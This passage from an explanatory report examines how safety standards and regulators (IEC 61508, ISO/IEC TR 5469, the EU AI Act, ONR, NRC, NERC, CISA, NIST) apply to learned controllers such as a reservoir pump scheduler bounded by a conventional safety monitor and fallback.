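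### Why learned software fits IEC 61508 poorly

Engineers don't run software for 340 years to demonstrate these rates. IEC 61508 uses failure-rate calculations for random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. It treats software faults as development mistakes, and for each SIL it recommends methods that should prevent or find them. Engineers write a specification, design modules that meet it, review the code, test each module, and trace every requirement to the code that implements it.

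Most of these methods assume that a person wrote the behaviour down. A neural network that has learned to run both pumps below 1.30 metres stores that rule across thousands of numbers set during training, rather than in a line of code. A reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies these numbers correctly without learning anything about when it will stop a pump.

Test coverage is less informative for a neural network than for conventional software. Engineers measure how much of a conventional program's code their tests have executed, because an untested branch may contain a fault. In a simple network like the village's model, every prediction executes the same multiplications, so a single test can reach 100% of the lines.

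Retraining also causes a problem under IEC 61508, which requires engineers to analyse the effect of any change to safety software and repeat the affected verification. A change to conventional code may affect only one module, but retraining can change every parameter in a network, so it is hard to argue that any of the old verification still applies. The 2010 edition of the standard barely mentions AI. Its software tables advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but this advice applies only to that technique, not to learned models in general.

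The standard can permit the reservoir's design, because it lets engineers treat a controller as ordinary equipment, outside the SIL scheme, if they meet four conditions. They must identify how the controller could fail dangerously, support the failure rate they assume with data, keep the controller independent of the safety functions that protect against its failures, and claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than one per 100,000 hours. The scheduler easily meets the last condition, because the town claims a rate of one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, a hundred times the minimum. Independence is harder to achieve because the scheduler and the fallback use the same two pumps.

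### Sorting AI by its role

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on this mismatch, sorts uses of AI by how close they are to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reservoir |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make its decisions | A learned model that cuts pump power in place of the float switch |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A learned diagnostic that flags a failing sensor in the monitor |
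| B1, B2 | Used only while developing a safety function | A language model that helps write or test the monitor's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The scheduler, whose bad commands cause handovers |
| D | Outside, and separated well enough to have no effect | A model that forecasts next year's electricity bill |

The scheduler belongs at level C, even though the monitor protects the reservoir from it. Each unsafe command is another occasion on which the monitor and fallback must work, so a scheduler that issues more of them needs a more reliable monitor. If the vendor's update raised unsafe commands from one per 1,000 hours to one per 100 hours, the reservoir's failure rate would rise tenfold even though every safety device worked as before. A vendor who describes the scheduler as "not safety-related" may be treating it as level D.

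The report also sorts AI by how well engineers can assure it. They can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards, and a small decision tree that someone can read might qualify. Existing standards aren't enough for class II, but engineers can identify other methods that would provide the necessary evidence. They can't identify such methods for class III. The boundary between classes II and III depends on the application as much as on the algorithm. A three-input network that a verifier can check completely might be class II, while one with 176 sensor inputs might be class III.

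TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025 and could change before publication, so a buyer whose vendor cites it should ask which part and which version.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, published a recommended practice called *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671) in 2023. It recommends something close to the assurance case in the previous section. The people responsible describe the whole system that contains the AI, identify what its users and others affected need from it, turn those needs into claims, and support the claims with evidence for as long as the system is in use. DNV has separate practices for data quality, simulation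 models and digital twins. All these practices are voluntary unless a contract requires them. For a water company, the DNV document is probably more useful than IEC 61508 as a guide to assuring the scheduler itself, but it doesn't produce a failure rate that could be used in place of a SIL.

### What has been certified

There appears to be no public example of a learned supervisory controller certified for a safety function. The well-documented deployments didn't need certification because their owners kept the safety functions outside the learned controller. The Japanese chemical plant kept its interlocks, and the chiller plants described by Luo and colleagues kept their old rules as a backup. Neither account reports a safety integrity level (SIL) for the learned controller.

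The Blue Dot Network, whose case study describes the Hwaseong waterworks, certifies the quality of infrastructure projects, including their sustainability and transparency, but its certification does not show how often a chemical dose might be wrong.

If a salesperson calls a learned controller "SIL certified", the town should read the certificate to see what it covers. It may cover the industrial computer that runs the model, the tool that compiled the code, or a conventional monitor that surrounds the network. A certified monitor would be valuable, but the certificate would be evidence only about the monitor. The certificate should also state the software version and the conditions of use, and the town should check whether it permits retraining. If it doesn't, a scheduler that retrains every night will no longer be covered after its first retraining.

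### The EU AI Act and the efficiency optimiser

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems. In infrastructure, a system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. For infrastructure systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside certifier.

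Classification therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that the failure test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

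A pump scheduler that exists to save electricity is a performance optimiser, so it doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Without a monitor, the scheduler could leave a town with no water during a fire, so it would very likely count as one. With an independent monitor and fallback, a failure normally just wastes some electricity, and the vendor has a good argument that the scheduler isn't high-risk.

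The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which date from May, before the amending law, support this argument. The draft excludes optimisers, and assessors using it should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. But one of its tests is narrower and hard to reconcile with the law. A system counts only if it performs one of six safety functions, each of which involves protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure or supervising another system that does. Emptying a reservoir leaves it physically undamaged, so on this test alone a scheduler that could empty one might not count, even though the law's second route concerns danger to people.

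The draft's examples don't settle the matter:

| System | High-risk in the draft? | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Traffic analysis that does not itself change the signals | No | It offers insights, and traffic can flow without it |
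| Traffic control that adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Prediction of network load in digital infrastructure | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Robots that patrol a heating plant and only detect problems | No | They cannot intervene |

The two traffic systems suggest that moving from advice to direct control can change the legal category, which is consistent with the engineering difference between them. The patrol robots are harder to explain, because the first of the six safety functions is to monitor and detect dangerous situations. No example covers a learned controller that sets targets for pumps, boilers or chillers.

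Advisory mode doesn't guarantee an exemption either. Providers can exempt a listed system if it only does preparatory work for a human decision, but the draft limits this to systems that supply general supporting information. A system that makes a specific recommendation, such as "stop pump 2 now", doesn't qualify. Its provider would have to argue that it isn't a safety component and so isn't a listed system at all.

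The European Commission also reads the law as covering only operators that a national government has designated as critical. The same scheduler could therefore be high-risk in a city and unregulated in a small town nearby. The Commission says its examples may be updated, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

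None of these duties applies yet. The amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Until they publish the others, a provider has to work out for itself how much robustness is enough.

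### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators demand the most evidence, and they examine it themselves. In Britain, a nuclear site's operator must write a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether it is adequate. ONR's principles set goals and mostly leave the choice of technology to the operator, so they do not ban learned models.

For computer-based safety systems, ONR expects an argument with two legs, so that a mistake in one should not also undermine the other. The first is "production excellence", evidence that the supplier developed the system well, to suitable standards and with thorough testing. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the development team examine the finished product by different methods. For the reservoir's monitor, the first leg might be the vendor's design reviews and module tests. The second might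 be a separate engineer's code analysis, plus 370 staged commands that the vendor hasn't seen.

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study written to advise the regulator, examined whether this approach would work for machine learning. It found that the principles were strong but that the detailed guidance would need interpretation and additional reasoning. Both legs become harder to build because the supplier has few mature standards to follow and an independent examiner can't easily see why a network made a decision. The study considers some remedies discussed in earlier sections of this report, including conservative Bayesian inference and safety monitors. Unless stated otherwise, it assumes that training ends before deployment, because a system that keeps learning may become unsafe later. A controller that retrains daily would therefore need arguments that the study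 mostly doesn't provide.

The study is five years old. In 2024, ONR and the US and Canadian regulators published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications, which are also advisory.

In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished assessing where its existing framework falls short for AI. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. It also names several ways that learned models can fail. Conditions may shift away from the training data, rare inputs may cause errors, and nobody may be able to tell why. There may also be no "test oracle", an independent source of the right answer to compare with the model's output. The reservoir's meters provide one for demand forecasts, but no such source exists for pump commands.

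The same paper mentions a 2026 proposed rule for microreactors in which the NRC anticipates autonomous operation. Even if a rule let a reactor run without operators at the controls, it would not necessarily let a neural network decide when to shut the reactor down.

Grosvenor and colleagues believe that nuclear, aviation and space authorities are converging on five requirements: a validated reference that makes the final decision, an independent check on every consequential action, explicit handling of unfamiliar conditions, a human who can override, and a documented life cycle. These requirements agree well with the engineering evidence. But Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that sells a system built on this pattern, and their abstract overstates the pattern's legal force by saying that guidance "now requires" it. They explain later in the paper that their sources, which include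 a gap assessment, a proposed rule, concept papers, an unfinished standard and academic research, do not form a single certification regime.

### The North American grid

Grid regulation, by contrast, applies mainly to utilities and their staff. NERC's mandatory reliability standards require, among other things, that the people who operate the transmission system in real time hold a NERC certificate and that utilities control changes to important computer systems. There is no corresponding certificate for a learned dispatch program. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats such tools mainly as support for these operators. The white paper is not binding, so an auditor can't find a utility in breach of it.

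The most specific proposal since then is in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group organised by the International Society of Automation, with research by Tim Roxey, NERC's former chief security officer. Participants came from NERC and from suppliers such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. The briefing isn't an official position of the society.

The group wants to restrict AI that affects how the grid balances supply with demand or coordinates reliability across a region. Other uses in generation, transmission and distribution would need case-by-case assessment. In nuclear plants, the group would restrict AI in "safety-related" systems and assess it case by case in systems that are merely "important to safety". Generative AI, such as a chatbot, should never control a high-consequence system autonomously, though it could advise a person who makes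 the final decision.

The briefing justifies this last line on the grounds that a generative model can respond differently to the same input, whereas machine learning can be deterministic and, in the group's view, mostly open to semi-formal verification. This seems too generous to machine learning. The village's model is deterministic, but it produces the same wrong forecast whenever it receives the same afternoon's data. The loose bounds researchers proved for power-grid networks are another reason for doubt. The companies in the group sell machine-learning products, so they have some interest in keeping those products permitted.

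The same briefing describes a better precedent, in which engineers applied bounded authority to conventional software decades before anyone proposed a learned scheduler. When nuclear plants replaced analogue circuits with digital ones in the 1990s, the new code was too large to verify formally. For certain very high-impact systems, engineers eventually surrounded the digital equipment with a simple logic device that they could test completely.

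### Guidance from cyber agencies and NIST

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and agencies in six other countries is the closest thing to a common checklist for AI in control systems. It advises utilities to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. It recommends that testing begin on dedicated equipment, starting with simple simulations and progressing to hardware in the loop. The system should move to the live plant for further tests only after enough testing on that equipment.

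The guidance also advises utilities to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. It gives no values, and could hardly do so for every plant. The reservoir's switching levels of 1.30 and 3.41 metres are such thresholds, as is the alarm on the running total of forecast errors. Without a calculation like the one behind the 1.30-metre level, a utility could follow the advice and still set a threshold too low to help.

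The agencies recommend limiting AI's direct control without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays. They warn that when AI acts directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice. This is reasonable, but experiments on automation bias suggest that a person who approves 96 commands a day is a weak check. The guidance also allows for other checks, such as alternative sensors and safety thresholds that trigger human intervention. For a scheduler, these probably contribute more than routine approval. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such environments.

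Compliance with the agencies' document is entirely voluntary. The agencies concede that current international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial control, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards infrastructure needs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans more detailed guidance. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, outlines an extension of NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. The extension would cover testing, deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. One example in the note is an optimiser that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors, which describes the reservoir's scheduler fairly well. Another is a plant-monitoring system that detects conditions outside those in which engineers have verified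 it, much like a check on the operating domain. The note sets no tests or pass marks. NIST's *Concept Note* page, last updated on 7 April 2026, has only the note and an invitation to join a mailing list, with no draft profile.

| Authority | Legal force | Main evidence | Who judges it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, oversight, accuracy | The provider, subject to later checks by authorities |
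| ONR | Site licence | A safety case, with development evidence and independent checks | ONR |
| NRC | Plant licence; guidance for AI still incomplete | Physics-based models expected in safety roles | NRC |
| NERC | Mandatory standards, none specific to learned control | Certified operators, controlled changes | Auditors |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Staged tests, reversion thresholds, monitoring | The utility |
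| NIST profile | Voluntary; only a concept note as of April 2026 | Not yet specified | The utility |

A town could meet most of these demands with the reservoir's full assurance case. A vendor might not be required to meet them, and could not meet any with only an accuracy figure and an energy bill.

### Blocked by the rules, or missed by them

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mainly bought Brussels more time. That criticism covers every kind of high-risk AI, but a water company might make a similar argument about its own systems. Suppose an assessor approves version 4.2 of the scheduler, a new housing estate then raises demand, and version 4.3 forecasts it correctly. If a new assessment takes six months, the town has to use the worse model until it is finished. Strict rules can also keep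 an old controller in use even though nobody ever had to justify it.

The suppliers' briefing reports that the lack of regulatory guidance also makes companies hesitate to invest. A utility may prefer to wait if it doesn't know what its regulator will accept in three years.

There is little evidence, however, that current rules prevent the kind of controller this report describes. Learned controllers have run chillers, a waterworks and a distillation column. Under IEC 61508, engineers can treat such a controller as ordinary equipment if separate safety functions protect the plant. The standards do obstruct replacing the float switch with a neural network, and the evidence so far gives no reason to make that easier.

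The opposite complaint, that safeguards are too weak, is better supported. Pendleton and colleagues argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than safeguards are being developed, that few guardrails have emerged, and that problems will be much more expensive to fix once the systems are built in. The suppliers' briefing adds that regulations usually apply to the plant's owner, not its equipment suppliers, and that only a few of the 16 US infrastructure sectors have a sector regulator.

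Under the EU AI Act, a controller can escape scrutiny by relying on safety devices that the Act doesn't cover. The Act excludes optimisers unless their failure is dangerous. The vendor calls its scheduler an optimiser and argues that its failure isn't dangerous because the monitor and fallback will take over. But the monitor is a few dozen lines of ordinary code and the fallback is a simple level controller, so neither is AI, and the Act doesn't require anyone to examine them. Other laws on water supply or machinery may require some examination, but perhaps not of whether the fallback can take over within ten minutes.

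The label "non-safety" is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the devices that justify it. IEC 61508 handles this better than the AI Act because it requires engineers to document a controller's dangerous failures, failure rate and independence from the protection before treating it as ordinary equipment. Regulators could apply the same rule to learned controllers, whatever a vendor calls them. An assessor would ask what happens if the controller sends its worst permitted command for as long as that could go unnoticed. Little more evidence is necessary if the result is a higher electricity bill, but if a reservoir would empty, the vendor has to show what prevents it.

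Utilities don't have to wait for this. The Commission's draft notes that a critical operator can write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing contracts without revealing its critical status. A town without that status could do the same, and could add the terms that matter most for a scheduler: the monitor's bench-test results, notice of every new model version, and the right to switch the learned part off.
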